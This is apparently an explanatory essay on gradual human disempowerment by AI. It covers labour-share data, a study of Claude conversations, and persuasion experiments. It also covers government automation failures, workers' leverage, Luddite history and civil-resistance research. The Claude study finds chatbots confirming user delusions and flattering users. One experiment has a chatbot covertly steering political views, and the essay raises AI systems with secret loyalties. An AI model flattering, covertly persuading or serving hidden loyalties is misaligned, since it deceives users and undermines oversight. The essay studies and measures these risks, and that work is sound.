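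The comparison with representatives leaves out voters' power to remove them. The argument from numbers depends on whether digital minds are conscious, which nobody knows, and on how many exist, which nobody can check. If they could vote, a company could win any election by making enough copies of one. Duvenaud asks whom people would be making the compromise with. He compares people to monkeys living beside a growing city. A single government might protect the monkeys' forest, but if many landowners are expanding, each has a reason to take a little more of it.

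A milder view is that humans could accept a peaceful decline. One commenter observed that most people don't regret the aristocracy's loss of power, since everyone else gained and many aristocrats still lived well. People might live comfortably among more powerful AI systems by trading with them and owning property, as pensioners do now, if laws protected the weak from the strong. The AI systems might also deserve moral consideration.

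Other readers doubted that the laws would last. Chimpanzees could not have stopped humans from taking their habitat by agreeing on property rights. Even if the laws last, ownership might not be enough. If AI systems can own property and start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 5%, AI systems will own half of all wealth after about 99 years. People could avoid this if equally good AI invested on their behalf, as Davidson expects.

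A commenter estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's output, and that share would shrink as the economy grew. But Duvenaud thinks an AI-run society might still come to see even this as indecent, if the acre that supports one family could support millions of digital minds. He notes that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses bigger than they need.

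There is a good case for handing over particular decisions to tested systems, which people will probably accept in medicine or engineering without much fuss, but a much weaker case for giving up the power to take those decisions back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return decisions to people, and concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their institutions in the meantime. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of many measures against gradual disempowerment because they could prevent the handoff he wants. But a good handoff can wait a few decades, and people may have no way to undo a bad one.

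### Whom should campaigners guard against?

It matters little to the nurse and the clerk whether their influence goes to an AI system or to a company's founders, so Davidson's objection doesn't help them. He finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power, without anybody plotting it, while the owners of capital and the controllers of AI keep theirs. Campaigners who accept everything he says still have a reason to act, but they have to choose their demands more carefully.

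Some demands reduce one danger but increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that AI which reliably follows human goals would give enormous power to whoever monopolised it. A campaign that asked only for obedient AI would therefore help a small elite entrench itself. Spreading powerful AI widely would weaken that elite, but Mowshowitz expects competition among many owners to push them all to stop supervising their AI.

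A campaign should therefore guard against both dangers, but give more weight to power concentrating in an elite. Davidson considers this far likelier than everyone losing power to well-aligned AI, and an elite consists of identifiable people whom voters and courts can still restrain. The Cognitive Revolution lists three dangers he sees in AI-enabled coups: AI systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI for a few people. Campaigners could press a government to publish whose instructions its AI systems follow, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and give the legislature and courts AI as capable as the president's. Testers looking for a hidden loyalty to a general might also find a system that was loyal to nobody.

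## How much of this can be measured today?

Gradual disempowerment is still mostly a forecast. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that Kulveit and his co-authors describe a scenario without giving it a probability or timetable. But they list things researchers could count to find out whether it is happening.

Kulveit and colleagues want measures for the economy, culture and states, and for how influence in one becomes influence in another, such as AI's part in lobbying. Official statisticians publish one of these measures every quarter, but most of the others are incomplete or don't exist.

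| Area | Proposed measure | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour share | Official US figures for every quarter since 1947 |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No standard series, because national accounts mix AI earnings with other income from capital |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and money it spends unsupervised | No public series |
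| Culture | Share of popular content that people made | Partial counts by researchers and some platforms |
| Culture | How many people have close relationships with AI | Surveys and studies of conversations |
| States | Complexity of legislation | Easy to count, but laws were growing longer well before AI |
| States | AI's role in law, policy and security | Individual cases, mostly from journalists, courts and inquiries |
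| States | How well elections and other democratic methods change what happens | Academic studies, but no regular measure |

The measures most closely tied to influence are missing. Income is easy to count because wages are recorded, but it is harder to measure how much influence people have over decisions. If a director signs a plan that her software drafted, the minutes will show a human decision.

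### Pay and jobs

American businesses outside farming paid workers 52.7% of the value of their output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported 52.8% for the previous quarter. The first estimate for that quarter was 52.9% (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026), so the latest drop is no bigger than an ordinary revision.

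Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses another official measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. On that measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The 49.6% figure leaves out what self-employed people earn, while the 52.7% includes an estimate for their work. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from a third method, so reading the three figures as a series would wrongly suggest that workers' share has collapsed.

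The long decline is real, but it is weak evidence about AI. Much of it came in the 2000s, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms.

Over the year to the third quarter, workers' hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Workers became slightly better off, but their share of output shrank, which is what the early stages of relative disempowerment would look like, whatever the cause. Steady pay wouldn't be very reassuring either, because in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise until shortly before they collapse.

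Employment in a single occupation can give an earlier signal. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks workforces, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centre jobs took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

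That is a modest fall over almost three years. However, in May, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that overseas call centre employment was still growing fast. Both reports could be right if companies were moving work abroad but cutting more jobs at home than they created elsewhere. Job counts also don't show whether workers who keep their jobs have lost the power to bargain for better pay because their employer could replace them.

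### How much do people use AI at work?

Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. The business figure is lower partly because the Census survey counts firms, so a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with 30,000.

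These figures include both an employee who has AI tidy up an email once a month and one who lets it set prices. For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied how people use the software at more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing. Staff increasingly supervised tasks they used to carry out themselves. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, software drafts replies to patients' messages and doctors edit the drafts. Some customer service workers who used to talk to customers now oversee a chatbot's conversations with them.

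Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on skills. Some tools let novices do work that used to take years to learn, while others required at least as much expertise as before. Employers also had a good deal of choice, because competition wasn't yet forcing them to automate everything they could. At one large insurer, staff proposed more than 300 uses for AI in 2023, and the company put about 30 into service. However, much of this evidence comes from interviews with managers at large companies that agreed to take part, and Google helped pay for the research.

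A supervisor may have a great deal of influence or almost none. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in an August 2026 paper, summarised by EconoTimes, that people may stop paying attention when an AI system keeps asking for their approval, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills supervisors need. Armstrong and Shah's companies had used these tools for about three years at most, which is probably too short a time to reveal much loss of skill.

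### Do people let chatbots think for them?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal loss of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

They studied what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which people's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Someone's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would lead to one of these outcomes. An AI model rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In the more worrying conversations, they also looked for signs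 that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| What the chatbot may distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
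| Actions | The user leaves many personal decisions to it | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

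Sharma and colleagues calculate that if 0.076% of conversations carry a severe risk of distorting beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. But events this rare are hard to count accurately. In the sample, 0.076% comes to about 1,140 conversations, and if the AI model wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those would be mistakes. The researchers checked the model against human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human one, but that isn't a demanding test on a scale with only four levels.

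The researchers also examined older conversations that users had rated, and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is worrying if companies train their systems to win approval.

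None of this measures influence over the economy or the state. Someone can adopt a foolish belief because a chatbot flattered them and still have a job and a vote. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. This is another forecast, and the conversations they studied can't test it.

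### Can AI change people's political views?

Two large experiments published in 2026 seem to disagree about this. In the first, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to an AI system moved about 13 points towards the side it argued for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said, they moved people only 9.7 points.

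The AI won by supplying more material. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

Talking to AI also affected what people did. When people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

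These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The second experiment tested persuasion that people hadn't agreed to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an unaltered chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

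The single conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion. It changed the answers of about 21 people in 100 on whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert persuasion changed about 1 in 100, and the true effect on that question could easily be zero. On a broader scale of attitudes to basic income, the covert effect was small but probably real.

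The two experiments are consistent. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades people in long conversations about the subject, and the single conversation in the American experiment also worked well. A chatbot persuading covertly, however, has to wait for a chance to bring the subject up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily and added features to encourage talk about the economy. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned.

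Velez and colleagues report enough detail to split the tenfold gap into two parts. They measure opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The covert chatbot shifted the average by 0.034 and the single conversation by 0.36. But the covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by only 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, its effect on the people it reached was

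0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Failing to reach people accounts for a factor of about two, and the weakness of the message for a factor of about five. The second factor is plausible because the covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation that mentioned it, compared with 212 for the open one. A company could make the message longer, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, people were somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

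This is fairly good news about the danger of a company secretly instructing its chatbot to swing an election, but it is less reassuring about open persuasion, which whoever has the best AI could use in text messages and online debates. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could also gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Neither experiment tests the slower cultural change that Kulveit expects.

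### Have governments already handed over decisions?

Some governments have already wrongly accused people of fraud or demanded money from them using software much simpler than today's AI. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, often without any official checking the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these accusations and found that 93% were wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual tax records, then demanded money back if the estimate didn't match what they had reported. It wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned the method in 2019.

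Courts and public inquiries have examined both cases, so the facts are well established. Both were handoffs, and the people affected had very little influence over decisions about their own money. But neither loss was permanent. Claimants sued, officials could still do the work another way, and both governments paid money back.

For military uses, the dispute is over how carefully people check the software's suggestions. The Israeli military has acknowledged using AI to help find targets in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence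 and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software contributed and that a person gave the approval, but outsiders can't determine how carefully that person checked without the military's records.

In Albania, it is too early to know how often officials will reject what the new purchasing software recommends.

Known cases are also a skewed sample, because people sue over bad decisions and so the public hears about software that fails. Gradual disempowerment is more likely to come from software that works, because nobody has much reason to investigate it.

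### Use, dependence and loss of control

People use AI when they give it a task. They depend on it when they could no longer do the task acceptably without it. They have lost control when they want a different result and can't get it, however hard they try.

Any of these can happen without the next. Most people who use AI for email could write their own emails. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who forgot how to navigate by the stars once they had satellite navigation. The sailors depend on the new system but still choose where to go. The people Robodebt pursued didn't depend on the software, but they had no control over it. Surveys of AI use therefore reveal little about dependence and even less about control.

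Dependence is fairly easy to test. A hospital or ministry could switch off its AI for a day and record how much of their usual work its staff completed. If they completed 90% one year and 50% three years later, the institution would have become more dependent.

Control is harder to test, because a human who approves nearly everything may be careless or may be supervising good software. Suppose an AI system recommends winners for 1,000 government contracts and gets 20 wrong. A clerk who checks nothing would approve 100% of the recommendations and one who catches every mistake would approve 98%, so an auditor who looked only at approval rates could hardly tell the two clerks apart.

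The auditor could find out by secretly adding 50 bad recommendations. The first clerk would catch none and the second would catch all 50. Airport security services already run a similar test, projecting images of weapons onto baggage scanners to check that staff are watching. The auditor would also need to know whether the clerk's corrections were kept, because a clerk who catches every mistake has no influence if her manager always reinstates the software's choice.

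### Which numbers would count for or against the argument?

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. It would help if researchers chose tests before seeing the results, since almost any trend can seem to confirm the hypothesis afterwards.

| Measure | Would count for the argument | Would count against it |
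|---|---|---|
| How governments treat people where the labour share has fallen most | They cut services or restrict rights more than other governments do | They treat people as well as other governments do |
| Planted errors | Supervisors catch fewer each year | Supervisors keep catching most of them |
| Days without AI | Organisations cope less well each year | Organisations keep coping |
| Attempts to overrule AI | Fewer succeed, even when voters or managers support them | They succeed as often as before |
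| Political views of regular chatbot users | They drift towards the positions of the companies or systems involved | They change no more than other people's |

The table omits some popular numbers because they would fit almost any theory. AI use will rise if the technology is useful, whether or not people lose influence. A falling labour share by itself means only that a larger share of income goes to owners of capital. If a few people own most of the capital, that is better evidence of power concentration.

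The first row matters most because it tests the claim that systems serve people less well once the systems no longer need them. It is also the hardest to fill in, because even the record low American labour share is above 50%. If the share fell to 20% somewhere and the government kept treating its citizens well for a generation, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Tests that use planted errors or days without AI can produce useful results within a year or two, but only if companies and governments agree to them or a law requires them.

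## Does automation weaken the leverage campaigns rely on?

If a campaign can't persuade the people in charge that it is right, it needs leverage, a way to make refusing worse for them than agreeing. Ordinary people have several sources of leverage, which automation affects very differently.

| Source | What gives it force | What AI could replace | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Politicians lose office if enough voters turn against them | The officials and troops who would stop obeying a leader who ignored the result | The legal power to remove a government, if somebody enforces it |
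| Strikes | Employers lose output they can't get elsewhere | The strikers' work | Jobs that AI can't do, or that laws or customers reserve for people |
| Taxes | Governments need revenue, and collecting it by force is expensive | Wages as the main tax base | Taxes on people's spending and property |
| Spending | Companies lose sales | Consumers, if companies sell mainly to each other and to governments | Boycotts by people who still have an income |
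| Refusal to carry out orders | Leaders can't act without staff and soldiers | The staff and soldiers | The few people who build, repair and secure the AI systems |
| Legitimacy | People obey more readily when they think a ruler has a right to rule | Some of the need for willing obedience, through surveillance | Leaders' need for allies, and their wish for approval |
| Lawsuits | Courts can make companies and governments pay or stop | Some legal work, which could make suing cheaper | The force of a judgment, if the government obeys the courts |
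| Local consent to building | Companies need land, power, water and permits in a particular place | Very little | The power to refuse, until the building is finished or a national government overrides it |

Automation most directly weakens strikes and the refusal of orders, because both consist of withholding work. It threatens votes and lawsuits less directly, since a machine can't replace a voter or a plaintiff, but these also lose force if a leader can safely ignore the result.

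By contrast, AI makes local consent more valuable. A company that no longer needs local workers still needs somewhere to put its data centre. However, residents can refuse a permit much more easily than they can close a data centre that hospitals and banks already use.

### When AI makes a strike stronger

Suppose a company earns 100 a day. Its staff want a raise that would cost 1,000, and they can afford to strike for 20 days. If the company can't operate without them, a strike costs it 2,000 (ignoring the wages it saves), so it should agree to the raise. If AI can keep 70% of the business running, the strike costs only 600, and the company should wait for the strike to end.

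But suppose the AI can't work without the staff and instead doubles what they produce. The company now earns 200 a day, and a strike costs it 4,000. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that workers lose economic and political bargaining power when machines become better substitutes for them, but keep it when machines extend what they can do. He thinks technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to choose substitution.

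The same technology can first strengthen workers' leverage and then weaken it, just as wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they collapse. A union's strikes might therefore become more effective than ever, then stop working a few years later.

People can refuse orders without a union. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) lists checks on power that exist only because organisations are made of people, who can quit, leak documents, refuse an order or, in the end, revolt. One example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. (Fisher says he refused to launch nuclear weapons, but Petrov's job was to report the alarm.) An AI system built to follow procedure might have passed the warning on. Fisher also points out that AI researchers have unusual power at the moment, because nobody can build advanced AI without them.

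Information may be a newer source of leverage. AI companies need people's writing, pictures and records, and *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that people who pooled theirs could bargain over access in a way that individuals can't. This could work for hospital records or a trade's unpublished know-how, but it is much less promising for anything companies have already copied from the internet.

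### The case for acting early

If people's leverage is going to shrink, they should use it now to win protections that will outlast it. Fisher argues that the longer people wait to act, the harder tyranny will be to resist, and that they may have no power left to fix their institutions once strong AI arrives.

Trade unions make a less dramatic version of this argument. In *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), the TUC, Britain's main union federation, describes a "window of leverage" for workers. Only about one in six British firms is adopting AI, and employers need their staff's expertise to make it work. Ford, for instance, rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. Governments that want faster adoption also need workers' votes. In *Strike while AI is hot*, IPPR, a British think tank, proposes securing this leverage in law by requiring employers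 to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, or even negotiate.

Brookings' *Workers must use their newfound leverage to protect their careers from automation* urged American workers to use an earlier "potentially narrow window of power", when supply chains were disrupted and Kellogg was in dispute with its workforce. Workers evidently still had some leverage in 2026, so campaigners should be wary of telling them that this is their last chance. But the TUC's reasons depend on AI still being hard to use well, which suggests that this window could close.

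In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) found a similar problem in the Industrial Revolution. Employers usually brought in machines when business was good and jobs were plentiful, so few people objected. When hard times returned, employers had already recruited new workers to run the machines. The old hand workers could still smash them, but the "strategic moment" for stopping the machines had passed.

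### When does waiting pay?

The main reason to wait is that people will know better what to ask for. Suppose a campaign that acts now has a 60% chance of winning, and the protection it demands has a 40% chance of working if adopted. Its chance of winning a protection that works is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Suppose also that with each year of waiting, further research raises the chance that the protection works by 10 percentage points, while the chance of winning falls by 6 points if leverage declines slowly, or by 15 if it declines fast.

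| When the campaign acts | Chance that the demand is right | Chance of winning, slow decline | Chance of a protection that works, slow decline | Chance of winning, fast decline | Chance of a protection that works, fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 60% | 24% | 60% | 24% |
| Year 1 | 50% | 54% | 27% | 45% | 22.5% |
| Year 2 | 60% | 48% | 28.8% | 30% | 18% |
| Year 3 | 70% | 42% | 29.4% | 15% | 10.5% |
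| Year 4 | 80% | 36% | 28.8% | 0% | 0% |

If its leverage declines slowly, the campaign does best to wait three years. Waiting the first year multiplies its knowledge by 1.25 and its chance of winning by 0.9, and because the product is more than 1, the wait is worthwhile. By the fourth year, the multipliers are about 1.14 and 0.86, and their product is slightly less than 1. If leverage declines fast, the campaign should act at once.

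Nobody knows whether the decline will be slow or fast. Waiting three years gains about 5 points if it is slow but loses 13.5 if it is fast. If the two are equally likely, waiting one year beats acting now by less than a point, and waiting three years is clearly worse.

The case for acting now is stronger for demands that need little further research, such as keeping staff who can run a service without AI. If a campaign is 80% sure of its demand, acting now gives it a 48% chance of success. Waiting a year would lower that chance to 46%, even if the campaign became 85% sure.

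A campaign that loses can also try again. In a slow decline, a campaign that acts now and tries again in year 3 if it loses has a 36% chance of getting a protection that works. Even if the early defeat halved its later chance of winning, the total would be about 30%, slightly better than waiting. Davidson's advice to wait therefore suits complicated demands in a slow decline, especially if a campaign gets only one attempt or might be stuck with a bad law.

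### Would people just watch?

All these calculations assume that leverage falls every year whatever people do. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios go wrong by assuming this kind of thing. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, reduce people to "relatively static onlookers". He says the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas real societies also push back, and he describes several ways this could happen.

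People respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if a company blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, the public may still turn against AI. Jedlička calls this "interpretation", and it can lead people to resist well before the harm occurs.

People who share an interpretation may then mobilise. Jedlička notes that the workers under threat are now often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. But mobilisation provokes countermobilisation. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" opposing a movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. The bloc would consist of AI companies' owners, staff and suppliers, and anyone else whose living depends on the industry.

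He also expects countries to differ. The European Union's worker protections might soften the shock, and China's Communist Party can control both the technology and the public debate, while the United States has mostly left companies alone. The loss of influence is therefore more likely to vary by country than to be uniform.

The last mechanism is reactance, a psychological term for the urge to recover a freedom that someone is taking away. An old man whose AI carer decides when he may go out might start to hate it. (He might also become fond of it, as Jedlička accepts.)

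There is some evidence that interpretation matters. *What is Work For?* (2026) sorted more than 5,000 workers by what they valued in a job. Those it calls transactional, roughly the people who work for the money, were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system. In Britain, they were also more in favour of dismantling existing political institutions than people who valued the work itself. Among workers who cared most about community or status, those who expected AI to take their job were more likely to favour redistribution. These are fairly small correlations, but they suggest that the same threat could produce either a campaign for higher taxes on the rich or a revolt against political institutions.

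The word "onlookers" is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who propose ways to respond and consider revolt, though they expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain it. Jedlička thinks history makes such a smooth transition unlikely, citing mainly two waves of machine-breaking in England.

### What did the machine-breakers win?

Jedlička describes the Luddites as textile workers who protested against power looms in 1811 and 1812. That description fits Lancashire and Cheshire, but Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) shows that the Luddites' targets varied by region. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked shearing frames that threatened their trade. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, knitters broke wide frames that employers used to make cheap, shoddy stockings with untrained labour.

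The knitting frames that workers broke in Nottinghamshire weren't new. Hobsbawm calls this kind of attack "collective bargaining by riot", a way to put pressure on employers over pay. Strikes were weak because knitters worked in scattered villages, had no strike fund and often rented their frames from the employer, who could easily find someone else to use them. Breaking the frames gave knitters another way to put pressure on employers, since strikebreakers couldn't use a broken frame.

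Rioting and machine-breaking often worked. Hobsbawm writes that Northumberland miners won a sizeable pay rise by rioting and burning pithead machinery in the 1740s. After weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. The Luddites did less well. Public talks with the Nottinghamshire employers failed in December 1811, and the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal and Spain in 1808. Binfield attributes the movement's end to soldiers and spies, but also to reopened trade, cheaper food and "some wage and usage concessions".

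The Swing Riots, which began in 1830, were a clearer case of resistance to new machines. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found that 26.1% of parishes known to have the machines had riots, compared with 13.6% of the others. To test whether the machines were a cause, they also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew mainly on lighter soils, and parishes with lighter soil had both more machines and more riots.

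Labourers attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, and many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. The courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. Hobsbawm writes that the labourers soon lost their pay rises, but that the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale".

An earlier version of the soil study tested this claim. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017, revised 2019) estimates that a parish at an average distance from the riots went on to adopt 42% more labour-saving machinery than a parish that had them, and had a third more inventors. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on what caused the riots, because it relies on distance instead of soil, and places far from the riots may have differed in other ways. The abstract of the published version omits the finding. Still, the finding agrees with Hobsbawm, who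 adds that many farmers disliked the machines too. Some even left theirs in the open for the crowd to destroy.

The riots may also have helped to change the constitution. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, compared 244 English constituencies in the 1831 election, in effect a referendum on extending the vote. Supporters of reform did better where there had been more riots within 10 kilometres. Reformers' average share of seats rose from 43% to 57%, and by the more cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of that rise. The Great Reform Act followed in 1832 and roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the English population.

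Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied an earlier vote on the bill, which the House of Commons passed by 302 to 301 in March 1831. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform also played an important part. Urban violence had some influence on members of parliament, but rural violence did not. The two findings are compatible if the riots frightened nearby voters more than politicians in London.

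The act gave the vote to people with more property, not to the labourers, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher. So the rioters slowed the spread of the machines for a while and probably helped other people gain political power, but those people didn't use it to help the rioters.

### Resistance that comes too late

These cases support Jedlička's claim that people fight back. They are weaker evidence about whether people could still win after AI had replaced them. Farmers could do without labourers in January but needed the same men for the harvest in August. Caprettini and Voth note in an earlier version of their paper that renewed demand for labour in the spring of 1831 did much to calm the protests. In an economy that AI could run all year, the labourers would have had no work to go back to, and farmers would have had less reason to settle.

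Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that AI strengthens campaigners' opponents. Hobsbawm reports that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced any Luddites, although plenty of small employers must have known who they were. A government that could search everyone's messages and track their phones wouldn't need informers. AI could also help campaigners draft lawsuits or find supporters, but a government or large company would probably have better systems and more of them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that AI-run platforms can already change pay and hiring faster than workers can organise a response.

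Jedlička's best answer is that people may resist early. His "social singularity" is a point at which just expecting very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. People who acted on that expectation would still have most of their leverage. But he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades or permanently.

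His own examples give some reason to expect resistance to come late. In an earlier version of their paper, Caprettini and Voth found that threshing machines were linked to only about a third as many extra riots in the parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. The employers Hobsbawm described met little opposition when they mechanised in good years. If AI replaces people gradually in a growing economy, many of them will find other jobs at first and have little reason to protest, even though that is when their strikes would hurt most. Campaigners would then have to organise people around a loss that most of them had not yet felt.

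## What does research show campaigns can achieve?

The best-measured campaigns are attempts to overthrow a government or win independence, because it is fairly easy to tell whether they succeeded. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns of this kind in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the comparison to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, just over half of which relied overwhelmingly on unarmed methods such as strikes and demonstrations. Chenoweth counts a campaign as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

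| Result | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Partly succeeded, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth thinks nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones mainly because more people, and more kinds of people, join them. Broad participation makes people the government depends on more likely to change sides. For example, Serbian security forces refused to fire on demonstrators in 2000, and many white business owners in South Africa came out against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

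Organisers don't choose their methods at random, though. People may take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often after Chenoweth allows for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength, but no dataset records everything the organisers knew when they chose their methods. About 40% of the campaigns classed as nonviolent had a violent fringe.

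The same research produced the "3.5% rule", Chenoweth's observation that no government in the original data had survived a campaign that drew at least 3.5% of the population at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth later named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warned activists not to treat the figure as a law. Most successful campaigns were smaller. In the 1990s, when up to 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, the average one involved 2.7% of the population. A huge crowd may also be a sign the government has already lost its support.

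Bahrain is the more worrying exception. The monarchy had recruited many of its police abroad and brought in Saudi troops, so protesters had little chance of winning over the men facing them. Protesters would have even less chance of winning over an automated force.

Campaigns' success rates have fallen sharply since 2010. Chenoweth attributes this more to changes in the campaigns themselves than to cleverer governments. Average peak participation fell to 1.3% of the population, and more than half of the campaigns had violent fringes, up from about a third. Organisers also relied too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to arrange online, and too little on strikes, which take longer to prepare and do more economic damage. The two explanations are hard to separate, because governments infiltrate movements to provoke violence and track protesters through the same online tools that organisers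 use.

### Did the protest matter, or only the anger behind it?

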